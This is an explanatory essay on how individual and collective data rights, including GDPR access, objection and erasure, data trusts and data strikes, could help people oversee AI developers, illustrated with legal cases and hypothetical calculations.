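# Individual and collective data rights as means of overseeing AI developers

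## What are data rights, and what does oversight of AI need?

Data rights are legal entitlements to know that an organisation holds certain information, to get a copy of it, to correct or delete it, to object to its use, or to have some say in what happens to it. The best-known set is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. *Data protection beyond data rights* (Duncan, 2023) describes how the same approach then spread to jurisdictions around the world. Companies build AI models from very large collections of data, much of it written by people or describing them, so campaigners, scholars and regulators have come to treat data rights as one way of overseeing AI developers.

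People disagree about who should have these rights. On the individual view, the person the data are about holds and uses them. On the collective view, a group should hold or use them, or a body should do so on the group's behalf. MyData's *In this together*, a joint essay by four advocacy organisations, traces much of the apparent conflict to ambiguous words and treats the two approaches as complementary.

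### The basic terms

Article 4 of the GDPR, in the text that Luxembourg's data protection authority CNPD publishes as *CHAPTER I*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Even without a name, a location record, an online identifier or a combination of traits counts as personal data if it points to one human being, who is called the data subject. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A developer that collects web pages to train a model is normally the controller for the training, and an employer that runs job applications through the finished model is normally a controller for that use.

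Information that falls outside the definition of personal data carries no GDPR rights, and how far that definition reaches is politically contested. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package to amend EU digital laws, would change the wording. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor strongly urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* statement that it would significantly narrow the concept. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. Negotiations between the EU institutions are still to come.

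Training also differs from deployment. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) defines a model's development as everything before its use, including writing code and collecting and preparing data. Training is the part of development in which the model learns from the data. Deployment covers the model's use and any operations after development. Training and deployment may involve different people, since the EDPB observed that developers often design models to make inferences about individuals other than those whose data went into the training. For example, a CV that someone submitted in 2015 may help train a model that an employer uses to score a stranger's application in 2026. The person who submitted the CV is a data subject of the training, but the model may never be used on them. The stranger is a data subject when the employer scores the application, but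 may have no data in the training set and so no personal right to ask about it. Neither person must have consented, because consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds and developers usually rely on another for training.

### Three questions inside "individual or collective"

The phrase "individual or collective" conflates whose interest a right protects, who legally holds it, and who may exercise it. A single mechanism can be individual in one of these respects and collective in another.

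*Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* (Tennison, 2024) applies a typology from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha to an algorithm that sifts CVs. A woman who is denied a job because the algorithm discriminates suffers an individual harm. If fewer women become software engineers as a result, women suffer a collective harm, including those who never applied. A less equal society also harms everyone in it. Some of the people with most at stake may not be data subjects at all. Tennison gives the example of residents whose streets fill with traffic because navigation software uses aggregate congestion data to route drivers there.

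Groups also differ in whether their members know that they belong to one. MyData distinguishes "express" groups, which people choose to join, such as trade unions and political parties, from "automatic" groups, which others place them in, such as marketing categories and sets of patients with matching symptoms. Job applicants whom a hiring model marks down form an automatic group. They have no membership list or chair, which is a practical difficulty for any scheme that relies on the group to act. There is also a philosophical difficulty, because choice theory treats a group's right as only the sum of its members' choices, while interest theory holds that the group has interests of its own, which may exceed that sum and may even override what an individual member wants.

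The GDPR protects natural persons, and MyData finds that codified data rights exist almost exclusively for individuals. The few exceptions, such as British Columbia's Anti-Racism Data Act, mostly concern Indigenous peoples. Elsewhere, a "group data right" is usually a moral claim or a proposal.

Yet an organisation can help a person enforce their data rights. Under Article 80, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 80 GDPR Representation of data subjects*, a data subject may mandate a qualifying non-profit body to complain to a regulator and go to court on their behalf. Member states may also let such bodies act without a mandate, and the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed this for consumer associations, according to the National Law Review's *CJEU rules consumer associations can file data infringement class actions*. It is less clear how much further people can delegate their rights. MyData reports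 that people cannot hand their GDPR rights to a body such as a data cooperative, but it cites the 2020 proposal for the EU's Data Governance Act. Duncan interprets the final act, adopted in 2022, as allowing intermediaries to help people exercise those rights and to negotiate terms of use collectively. This legal basis may change, since the Digital Omnibus would repeal the act as a separate law, according to its full title in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026).

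The main mechanisms therefore sit in different places:

- The GDPR chiefly protects individual interests and gives its rights to individuals, while allowing non-profit bodies to exercise some of them.
- In a data trust, trustees manage data, or rights over data, with a duty of loyalty to the beneficiaries. The interest may be personal or shared, but the trustees do the exercising.
- Under a collective licence, one body grants permission for many rightsholders on common terms. It serves the people who own rights in the material, who are not necessarily the people a model affects.
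- A data dividend serves an interest in income, either the public's or the contributors'. Its recipients have a claim to money and ordinarily nothing to exercise against the developer.
- Workers' information rights can be collective on all three counts, because a works council or similar body may hold and use them itself for the workforce.

### Five kinds of access

What oversight needs is a separate matter from who holds the right. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes a lopsided arrangement in which outside researchers often can only put queries to a finished product, while a company's own teams may see the model's internals and the training process. No single actor sees everything, and the internal teams can miss behaviour that appears only in real use. A data right may open one part of this and leave the rest shut. Five kinds of access are worth distinguishing:

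- public disclosure of the sources of training data;
- a person's access to their own data and to the reasons for a decision about them;
- records that cover a whole group;
- inspection of internal documents, models and systems;
- the power to have a practice changed or stopped.

Suppose a company sells employers a model that scores job applications, and a 52-year-old woman is rejected. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a real dispute of this type, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening software disqualified job seekers aged 40 and over (summarised in CDF Labor Law, 2026).

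Public disclosure might tell the applicant that the developer trained the model on ten years of hiring records from technology firms. She would have grounds for suspicion, since few of the successful candidates in such records may be over 50, but she would not know how the model treats her. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that even the complete training data would not show her this, because the same data can produce many models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the learning algorithm, architecture and settings the developer chooses.

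Access to her own file could reveal a missing qualification or a wrong date, and an explanation might identify the factors that lowered her score. She could act on this information. But a fair model and a discriminatory one could both give her that low score, and she has nothing to compare it with.

To make a comparison, she needs records of the whole group. If 200 of 1,000 applicants under 40 pass the screen and 120 of 1,000 older applicants do, the selection rates are 20% and 12%, and the impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.6. Chance would almost never produce such a gap between groups of that size. If 10 of 50 younger applicants and 6 of 50 older applicants pass, the ratio is still 0.6, but chance could easily explain it. Cen and Alur therefore treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever wants to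 overturn it bears the burden of proof.

New York City requires figures of this kind. Its Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and a summary is public. What these audits can find depends on who chooses the categories. The rules require impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age, so an audit that met the minimum could miss the age discrimination that the Workday plaintiffs allege. Auditors may not infer a missing race or sex, so that part of the analysis leaves out applicants who did not state theirs. Even complete group records show only that a gap exists, not what in the model causes it.

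Inspecting an AI system can reveal why it behaves as it does. The most limited form of inspection is black-box access, in which an auditor chooses the inputs and observes the outputs, for instance by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the year of graduation. Cen and Alur regard this as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because it tests the actual model that employers will use. But it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes two further forms, white-box access to the model's weights and internal computations, and "outside-the-box" access to source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. Such material can matter a good deal, as an example from Cen and Alur shows. Around 2017, a formula in Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times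 the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. The public learned of the problem only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

The Workday plaintiffs have tried to get this kind of material. A 2025 ruling let the lead plaintiff notify others in a similar position so that they could opt in to a collective action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. But on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that the court found the data privileged because Workday's attorneys had curated it. So even a collective action, with a court's disclosure procedure available, did not get the plaintiffs the company's own bias tests. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.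 Lawyers at Duane Morris noted that a June 2026 ruling on Workday's motion to dismiss was not a final judgment on the merits.

Publication cannot fully replace inspection. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They write about the safety and security of the most capable models, but their argument also applies to hiring. They want independent auditors to have secure access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to what the audit is meant to establish. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Inspecting only the developer would also not show how each employer uses the scores.

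The power to change or stop a practice does not by itself provide information about it. A regulator who knew only the ratio of 0.6 could suspend the hiring tool, but would struggle to say what would be enough to fix it. Removing dates of birth, for example, would leave graduation years in the data, and those also indicate age.

### From information to leverage

Leverage is the ability to make a developer do something, either by withholding what it needs or by penalizing it. A right to information provides neither means. Its holder may learn of a bad practice and be unable to end it, and the developer may reasonably conclude that disclosing the practice is easier than reforming it.

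Tennison reports a legal analysis by the law firm AWO that shows how wide the gap can be. It examined an imagined case in which London's police use anonymised crime statistics to decide where to send patrols, and so send more officers to neighbourhoods with many ethnic minority residents. Much of the underlying data would already be public. But to challenge the system, residents would have to seek judicial review within three months and find at least £20,000 to £30,000. Even if they won, they would get no compensation, and nothing might change. The case is hypothetical and the law is British, but the obstacles are ordinary. Sanctions can also be weak. Cen and Alur put the penalty under New York's hiring law at up to $1,500 per instance, which might matter to a large employer only if there were many instances.

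Information can still help people gain leverage, but there is an old disagreement about how. A lecture on *The Collective Use of Access Rights* contrasts two traditions. Alan Westin saw access to personal data as a matter of due process, which lets individuals understand and contest decisions about them. Stefano Rodotà saw it as a way to reverse power, and thought it would reach its full potential only within a system of collective empowerment. Mahieu and Ausloos (2020) favor the collective reading in *Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights*, and complained to the European Commission that authorities neither acknowledge nor properly enforce the collective dimension of these rights. Ausloos and Veale propose that researchers use individual rights to obtain datasets that companies keep closed, though they call the method very much in its infancy.

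Withholding data depends on control rather than knowledge. A group can demand terms if it alone controls data that a developer wants. If the developer already has a copy, the group has little to bargain with, and MyData points out that many technical schemes for "taking back" data leave the original holder's copy in place. A group also need not use its bargaining power for oversight. Some of the intermediaries that Duncan examined proposed to negotiate limits on how companies use their members' data, while others wanted payment.

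## Why might individual consent be too weak against AI developers?

Refusing consent is the simplest way for one person to withhold data from a developer, but it may achieve little. The developer can often infer what it wants to know from other people's data, and losing a single record rarely makes a difference to it. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen has developed the argument about inference most fully. Computer scientists have studied the effect of missing records, mainly by simulating what happens to a system when its users withdraw their data.

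### People who never agreed

*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) starts from a real database of tattoo pictures. In 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to pictures of thousands of prisoners' and arrestees' tattoos to develop software that recognises individuals and gang signs. Viljoen imagines a company, TattooView AI, that sells such software to the police. A prison photographs Adam's tattoo, and the police later use the picture to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo, as a suspected gang member. In this example, a stronger right to refuse would help both men. Adam would probably use it, and the police could not then use his picture against Ben.

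In Viljoen's next version of the example, Adam has left the gang and regrets joining it. He posts a picture of his tattoo on a website for enthusiasts and labels it a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. TattooView buys the website and trains its software on the pictures. Adam has agreed to all of this and approves of the result, but the police still detain Ben.

Adam and TattooView have what Viljoen calls a vertical relation, one between a data subject and the organisation that collects the data. Contracts and privacy law mostly govern vertical relations. Adam and Ben have a horizontal relation, which connects people who share a trait. More broadly, it connects everyone whose tattoo pictures went into the software with everyone the police might stop because of it. Ben's interest is the same whether the picture came from Adam, another stranger or Ben himself.

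A customer of a DNA-testing company in effect consents for a whole family, even though, as Viljoen writes in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, "I cannot consent on behalf of another." Data can also reveal things about people who are unrelated to those who supplied it. Viljoen imagines a woman, Amy, who wants to keep an early pregnancy private. Even if she avoids every fertility app, an advertiser may still put the chance that she is pregnant at 95%, because she shares several traits with women known to be pregnant. Tennison points out that deletion may not solve the problem either, since a company may be able to reconstruct what it erased about one person from what it knows about others.

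Viljoen distinguishes these effects on third parties from pollution, which is a side effect that a factory owner would gladly be rid of. A data company collects Adam's data largely to predict or influence people like Ben, and giving Adam a better bargain leaves that motive in place.

The person who consents may also have the least to lose. In another of Viljoen's examples, Alice installs an Amazon Ring video doorbell and shares its alerts with neighbours and the police. Her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, had no say, but Cara runs a greater risk of violence as a result. These invented cases show who lacks a say, but not how often harm follows. In a real case Viljoen describes, US immigration authorities bought phone location data from a company called Venntel, which got it from ordinary games and weather apps. The authorities used the data to find and arrest suspected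 undocumented immigrants. Most users of those apps faced almost no such risk from sharing their location.

### More control or more pay

Many reformers would respond by strengthening the individual's position. Some want firmer rights of control over personal data because they see the data as an extension of the person. Others see data as property or a product of labour and want companies to pay for them. The economist Glen Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner, for example, have proposed a labour market for data.

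Viljoen argues that paying people for their data would not help Ben and might make matters worse. Payment gives people another reason to hand over data, and those who most need the money feel the most pressure to sell. Sellers also struggle to judge the risk. People who tagged their friends in photographs in 2009 could not have known that companies would use the pictures a decade later to build facial recognition for the police. Sellers bargain from a weak position because they are scattered, know little about how the buyer profits, and each offer a record worth almost nothing on its own.

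Rights of control might stop a company from using Adam's data against him, but they would not stop it from using the same data against Ben, even though both men have the same interest in keeping tattoos out of police software. Viljoen calls it "arbitrary and nonsensical" to protect only one of them.

This criticism applies more to consent than to the GDPR as a whole. Viljoen acknowledges that the GDPR also imposes duties on companies regardless of what individuals choose, although scholars disagree about whether those duties protect more than individual interests. Under European law, Ben would be in the same position as the stranger whose CV a model scores. He would have rights over the use of his own picture but no say in how the company trained the software. Developers also usually rely on a legal ground other than consent when they train models.

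### Watercorp and Waterorg

If individual choice cannot settle which uses of data are legitimate, something else has to. Viljoen explores this problem by imagining two organisations that record how every household in a town uses water, down to the kettle and the toothbrush. Watercorp, a company, might use the records to raise prices at peak times, steer people towards a client's bottled drinks, or sell what it learns to insurers and employers. Waterorg, the public water authority of a drought-prone area, wants to share out water fairly as supplies shrink. The driest districts are also the poorest, and more of their residents belong to minorities.

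A test based on consent or payment does not distinguish Waterorg from Watercorp. Under it, both organisations do wrong if they take data from unwilling households, and neither does if every household agrees or receives a fair price. Viljoen thinks the important difference is that residents can influence Waterorg's purposes through democratic institutions, and that constitutional law limits what it does with the data. Watercorp's customers can at most leave or ask for money.

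Viljoen then considers Cate, a resident who fears that Waterorg's plans will restrict her water. Withholding her records would not help, because the authority can estimate her use from similar households nearby. But if many people refused, the plans would become less accurate for everyone, and the poorest districts would suffer most. Viljoen concludes that the town should decide collectively, and that compulsory collection can be legitimate if everyone affected has a real say in its purposes. Viljoen would build on bodies such as census offices and public libraries, and discusses public data trusts as another possibility.

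The comparison favors the public side because it assumes Waterorg is well run. A real public authority might pass the records to the police or ignore a district that rarely votes. Viljoen judges such bodies by whether people can shape data collection as equals, but a town would still have to build an institution that met that standard. AI developers are mostly in Watercorp's position. People outside an AI company have no vote on what it trains or why, so they need either a law that gives them a say or enough bargaining power to demand one.

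### Harms without a data subject

Tennison extends the argument to cases in which the system uses no personal data about the people it affects. In one imagined British case, a railway company's algorithm sets fares from anonymous statistics on how full the trains are. In another, a social media company's software removes too many legitimate posts about LGBTQ+ life. The author of a deleted post can appeal, but the readers who would have wanted to see it do not know that it existed, and its removal involved no decision about them.

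Tennison gives three reasons for collective data rights. Communities, like individuals, have interests in privacy, autonomy and protection from harm. People find individual rights hard to use, and organisations could act for them. Affected communities may also detect a problem and get it corrected sooner than a legislature could. Tennison would start by requiring organisations to assess effects on communities and consult the people affected, allowing collective claims for harms too small to pursue individually, and requiring more openness about effects on groups.

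The railway case suggests that collective transparency matters most among these measures, more than a whole new set of remedies. Passengers already have a strong collective remedy under competition law. One person can sue on behalf of everyone who does not opt out, and outside funders often pay the initial costs because the damages may be very large. The main obstacle is that no passenger knows what a normal fare would be, so passengers may not notice the overcharging they could sue over.

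### How much is a refusal worth?

Individuals may also lack bargaining power. Someone may care a great deal about a model's effects and still have no data that its developer would miss. Viljoen writes that one individual's data are "essentially meaningless" in a typical data flow, although the data are very valuable in aggregate.

A calculation with hypothetical figures illustrates why individual consent might be too weak. Suppose a developer trains a model on one million records, one per person, and the model's error is proportional to N^-0.1, where N is the number of records. If a share *f* of people withdraw their records and the developer retrains without them, the error is multiplied by (1 − *f*)^-0.1. Suppose also that the developer loses $10 million a year for each 1% rise in error.

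| Records withdrawn | Rise in error | Developer's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00001% | $100 |
| 30% | 3.6% | $36 million |
| 90% | 26% | $260 million |

No company would open its models to an auditor to avoid losing $100. It might do so to avoid losing $36 million, if the audit cost less and the 300,000 people behind the threat were willing to carry it out. A group can therefore make one threat large enough to be worth answering, even though each member's record is still worth only about $120. The model's error also rises very slowly as people withdraw their data, and about 99.9% of them would have to withdraw to double it.

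Real data are less uniform than this. If one group supplies nearly all the recordings of a regional dialect and then withdraws them, the model could become much worse at handling that dialect even though the dataset barely shrinks.

### What studies of data strikes have found

In a "data strike", people coordinate to withhold or delete their data to put pressure on a company. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated such strikes against recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Quartz's *Is It Time for Netflix Subscribers to Go on Strike* reported their estimate that 30% of subscribers, or about 55 million people, would have to delete their data to cripple Netflix's recommendations.

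Few campaigns come close to that size. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) explains that social scientists use the term "critical mass" for the minimum number of people or amount of money that a collective action needs. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) recalls a single reporter who cut five technology giants out of her life for six weeks, which made her miserable without the companies noticing.

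*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) attributes the weakness of small strikes to diminishing returns, the same effect that flattens the curve in the example above. A company that has a great deal of data loses little when a few records are missing. The strikers usually suffer most, because a recommender with less data about them gives them worse recommendations. Organisers can make a strike more likely to succeed by recruiting the heaviest users or concentrating on one kind of data, such as ratings of a single film genre.

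Erasing a record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so strikers also need the company to retrain or delete the model. Vincent and colleagues call the failure to do so "data laundering". Strikes against public sources also harm bystanders. Many models learn from Wikipedia, but volunteers who kept information out of it would harm its readers and the small projects that rely on it, as well as the large developers.

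Diminishing returns can work in the public's favour when people give data to a competitor instead of withholding it. Vincent and Hecht proposed and tested this tactic in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*. According to Vincent and colleagues, data from about 20% of a system's users could bring a rival to around 80% of the best achievable performance. On the curve used above, a rival with a fifth of the data would make only 17% more errors than a developer with all of it. The rival would still need money and customers, and it might not be more open to auditors.

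A small group can also do damage through data poisoning, which means supplying false or manipulated data. In some experiments, altering less than 1% of the training set changed a classifier's performance. But poisoning may be illegal, it can harm other users, and companies work hard to detect it. If a company finds and deletes the bad records, the poisoning has only the effect of a small data strike, in which people withhold their data.

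These results may not fully apply to AI developers. The 2019 simulations concerned recommender systems, which learn continually from their own users, while a general-purpose model learns largely from material its developer gathered elsewhere. A drop in accuracy also does not guarantee that a developer will make concessions. Vincent and colleagues themselves described data leverage in 2020 as "an almost entirely untapped source of power". Later research has mostly assumed a single group acting alone, as *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) notes, whereas real groups differ in size, strategy and aims.

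*Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) describes a strike in which Facebook users demanded oversight of the company through monthly audits of its compliance with local laws and an independent investigation of every data breach since 2007. The essay is sceptical that such strikes succeed.

### What a developer can use instead

Even a large group has little leverage if the developer can replace the data its members withhold, and it can often do so with similar data from other people. Waterorg could do without Cate's records because her neighbours resembled her, and a developer can do without one writer's essays if thousands of others write in a similar way. In Viljoen's theory, this resemblance lets a company draw conclusions about people who refused. It also weakens their bargaining position, because the company loses little when they refuse.

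Computing power can replace some data too. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes robots that practise grasping virtual objects in a simulation, which saves the developer from collecting real examples. Developers can also use synthetic data, which a program generates, in place of some data collected from people. In the illustrative example, if 30% of people withdraw and the developer replaces two-thirds of the missing records with equally useful synthetic ones, error rises by about 1.1% instead of 3.6%. If 90% withdraw, replacing half of the missing records would cut the rise from 26% to about 6%.

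Developers can also use better training methods to offset the loss of data. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) distinguishes two effects of such methods: a developer can reach the same performance with less data, or better performance with the same data. A method that drew 43% more from each record would return the developer in the example to its old error rate after a 30% strike. The strikers would keep some leverage, because a competitor with the same method and all the data would still be ahead, which would hurt the developer in a close race.

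Both works predate today's large models, so they support the mechanism but cannot show how much of a data strike a developer could now offset. Withheld data is probably hardest to replace when it records events that a program cannot invent, such as how patients responded to a new drug or what drivers earned last month. Groups that control such data have a better chance of bargaining than the public has over ordinary web text.

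### What individual rights still do

Individual rights still matter, because a group can mistreat its own members. The legal scholar Asaf Lubin warns that collective data rights could create "unjust collectives" that put the majority's interests first. Tennison replies that many data systems already work best for the majority, and that minorities most need collective rights. But Tennison accepts that any law creating these rights would have to protect minorities within the group, and that collective rights are poorly suited to individual harms.

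Dissenters therefore need rights that a vote cannot take away. Viljoen partly agrees, arguing that even under democratic control of data, individuals should have rights against anyone who singles them out or re-identifies them from data meant to reveal general trends. They should also have rights over the biometric identifiers used to verify who they are. Viljoen also recognises that people in the same position may want different things. A ban on collecting data about early pregnancy might protect Amy, but it would stop other women from using a fertility app they value. It is less clear how far a dissenter like Cate could resist compulsory collection, and supporters of individual rights have good reason to demand an answer.

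Individual rights are also easier to start using. A person can request a copy of their data, or take a company to court to enforce a legal right, without first finding the other members of a group, agreeing on demands or choosing a representative. Collective rights raise all of these problems, and Tennison notes that it may be unclear who could legitimately consent on a community's behalf. People can also combine individual rights later, as Uber drivers did when they pooled their own records to audit the company's pay system.

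Finally, the bargaining example considers only a person's power to withhold data. Someone with one record in a million has no market power, but a developer's legal duty to answer that person's request does not shrink as the dataset grows. Even if the developer would ignore a threat to withdraw the record, it may still have to tell the person what data it holds about them and how it uses that data.

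## What can one person demand from an AI developer under the GDPR?

Under the GDPR, a developer can often train a model on someone's personal data without asking them, because consent is only one of six grounds on which an organisation may use personal data. But the regulation also lets each person make certain demands of whoever holds their data, and most of these apply whether or not the person consented.

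### The six legal grounds

Under Article 6, an organisation may use personal data if the person consents, or if the use is necessary for a contract with that person, to meet a legal obligation, to protect someone's vital interests, to carry out a public task, or to pursue legitimate interests that the person's own rights do not outweigh.

Most of these grounds are of little use for training a general-purpose model. Consent must be specific and informed, and people can withdraw it at any time. A developer that has copied billions of web pages does not know whom to ask, and would struggle to act on withdrawals after training. A contract might cover some uses of a paying customer's data, but not data about other people who appear in the web pages. The legal-obligation ground does not apply because no law requires a company to build a chatbot, and the public-task ground mainly serves public bodies.

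That leaves legitimate interests. Meta already argues that this ground lets it train AI on Europeans' public posts, according to Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026). Other providers often rely on it too, though *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that their right to do so has been legally contested.

### The three-step test

The EDPB explained how legitimate interests apply to AI in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. A developer that relies on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test of purpose, necessity and balancing.

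The purpose step requires the developer to have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB's examples include improving the detection of cyber threats and developing a conversational agent to assist users. The interest can be commercial, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in October 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors (C-621/22).

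Necessity depends on whether the developer could achieve the same purpose less intrusively. In the tennis case, the Court observed that the association could have asked its members first. A company that scrapes the web has no membership list, so it can more plausibly argue that asking first was impractical. A regulator could still ask why it needs names and telephone numbers, or whether a smaller dataset would do.

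The balancing test weighs the developer's interest against the effect on people, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. The EDPB looks at the setting in which people shared the data, their relationship with the developer and whether they knew the data were online. It does not accept that people expect AI training merely because their data are public. Safeguards can shift the balance. A developer might leave out websites that are likely to contain sensitive material, respect machine-readable refusals, or wait between collecting data and training on them so that people have time to object. It might also offer an unconditional opt-out, which is more than the GDPR requires.

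The developer carries out this test itself and needs nobody's permission before it starts training. It must tell people which interest it is pursuing, but no provision expressly entitles them to read the full assessment. An outsider who doubts the result therefore usually has to complain to a regulator or sue.

Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless a separate exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. A developer may use sensitive facts that people have manifestly made public about themselves, but web pages also contain sensitive facts that others have published about them. This is probably the weakest point in the legal case for training on scraped text, and Opinion 28/2024 did not examine it.

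### Does the model itself contain personal data?

Suppose Marta, a nurse in Belgium, posted about a back injury under her own name in 2014. Ten years later, a developer copied the post into a training set and trained a chatbot on that set. The copy in the training set is clearly personal data. It is less clear whether the trained model also contains personal data, and much of what Marta can demand depends on the answer.

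A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It does not keep an indexed file of the pages it learned from. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models therefore store no personal data, and that people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself.

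Experiments make that view hard to defend as a blanket claim. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word from its training data, including people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses. This effect, called memorisation, is more likely when the same text appears many times in the training set, so it may be impossible to recover any of Marta's post if it appeared only once.

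The EDPB chose a case-by-case test for whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It must be unlikely to an insignificant degree both that someone could extract the data of people in the training set from the model and that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the developer must document why its model passes.

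The EDPB gave no numerical threshold, and small probabilities add up in a large model. If each of ten million people had a one in 100,000 chance of having their data extracted, about 100 people would be exposed.

### The right to information

A developer that collects data directly from users must give them a notice under Article 13. It must identify itself and state the purpose, the legal ground, the recipients, how long it will keep the data and what rights users have. Marta did not deal with the developer, so Article 14 applies to her. In principle the developer should also tell her, within a month, where it got her data.

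In practice, the company is unlikely to write to Marta. Article 14 has an exception for cases where informing each person would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and a company that has scraped data from hundreds of millions of people can make a strong case that it applies. The company must then protect people's interests in other ways, including by publishing the information it would otherwise have sent them. Marta may therefore find a privacy policy that mentions "publicly available sources", but she will not learn from it whether her post was one of them.

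The Digital Omnibus may also loosen a company's duty to inform people when it collects data directly from them. A Council draft from May 2026 included an exemption from this duty, set out in Article 13, that did not cover employment or dealings with public authorities, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

### The right of access

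Marta can send the developer a subject access request under Article 15 to find out whether it has her data. She does not have to give a reason, and the request is normally free. The developer must reply within a month, or within three months in difficult cases. If it has her data, she can demand a copy, along with information on why the developer processes the data, where it came from and who receives it.

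Access requests work well for data attached to an account. If Marta uses the chatbot, the developer can look up her conversations and send them to her. A training set is harder to search. A search for her name might find the 2014 post, but it would also find other people called Marta and would miss a page that calls her "the nurse at number 12". Under Article 11, a developer that can show it cannot identify her in the data may decline the request unless she supplies details that allow it to identify her. The web address of the post would help, but she would already have to know what she is trying to find out.

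Nobody can look Marta up in the weights in the same way. The developer can ask the chatbot about her, but if her data doesn't appear, that does little to prove the model can't reveal it. Suppose the model gives her telephone number in one of every 500 answers to a particular question. A tester who asks it 100 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing the number (0.998^100 ≈ 0.82). A more persistent tester, or one with access to the weights, might still find it.

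Even a complete reply to an access request would cover only one person's data, but it could still reveal a gap in the developer's public account of its sources. For example, the developer might confirm that it holds a post from a forum it had never named as a source.

### Correction and erasure

Article 16 entitles Marta to have inaccurate data corrected. Under Article 17, she could demand that the developer erase data if it no longer needs the data, if it used the data unlawfully, or if she objects and it has no overriding reason to keep using the data. The right to erasure has exceptions, for example where the use is necessary for freedom of expression or for legal claims.

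Deleting her post from the training set is technically simple once the developer has found it, and it keeps the post out of future models trained on that set. Retraining the existing model from scratch could remove the post from that model too, but could cost millions of euros. The developer could also add a filter that stops the chatbot from answering questions about her, which may protect her from most users while leaving whatever the model has memorised in place.

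It can be difficult to get an AI developer to correct or disclose personal data. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The complainant also made an access request but could not find out what data OpenAI held about them.

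Researchers have looked for ways to remove data from a model that require less computation, a field known as machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the training data into shards, training a smaller model on each and combining the models' predictions. To delete Marta's record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contains it.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires about 5% of the work of full retraining. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If *k* requests fall at random across *S* shards, the expected proportion of shards to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*. For 20 shards, that is 64% after 20 requests and over 99% after 100. The developer can save money by handling requests in batches, but people then have to wait longer. The developer also has to set up the method before training, and dividing the data can make the combined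 model less accurate. Other methods adjust a finished model directly, but verifying that they have removed the data is harder.

The law is also unsettled. If the model is anonymous by the EDPB's test, Marta has no right to have anything erased from it. If it contains her data, the right of erasure extends to the model in principle. The EDPB's opinion leaves the remedy to regulators, who can consider what is proportionate, and does not say that every successful request requires retraining. A developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download must tell recipients about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The developer has no practical way to change the copies on their computers.

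### The right to object

Because the developer relies on legitimate interests, Marta has a right to object that she would not have if it relied on her consent. Under Article 21 she can object at any time, for reasons relating to her particular situation. The developer must then stop using her data unless it shows that it has compelling reasons that override her interests, or that it needs the data for a legal claim. If the developer used her data for direct marketing, she could object without giving a reason, and it could not refuse.

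An objection before training can keep her post out of the model, but a later one raises the same difficulties as erasure. This is why the EDPB suggested a gap between collection and training. The notice is also very important, because someone who learns of the training a year later has missed the most effective time to object.

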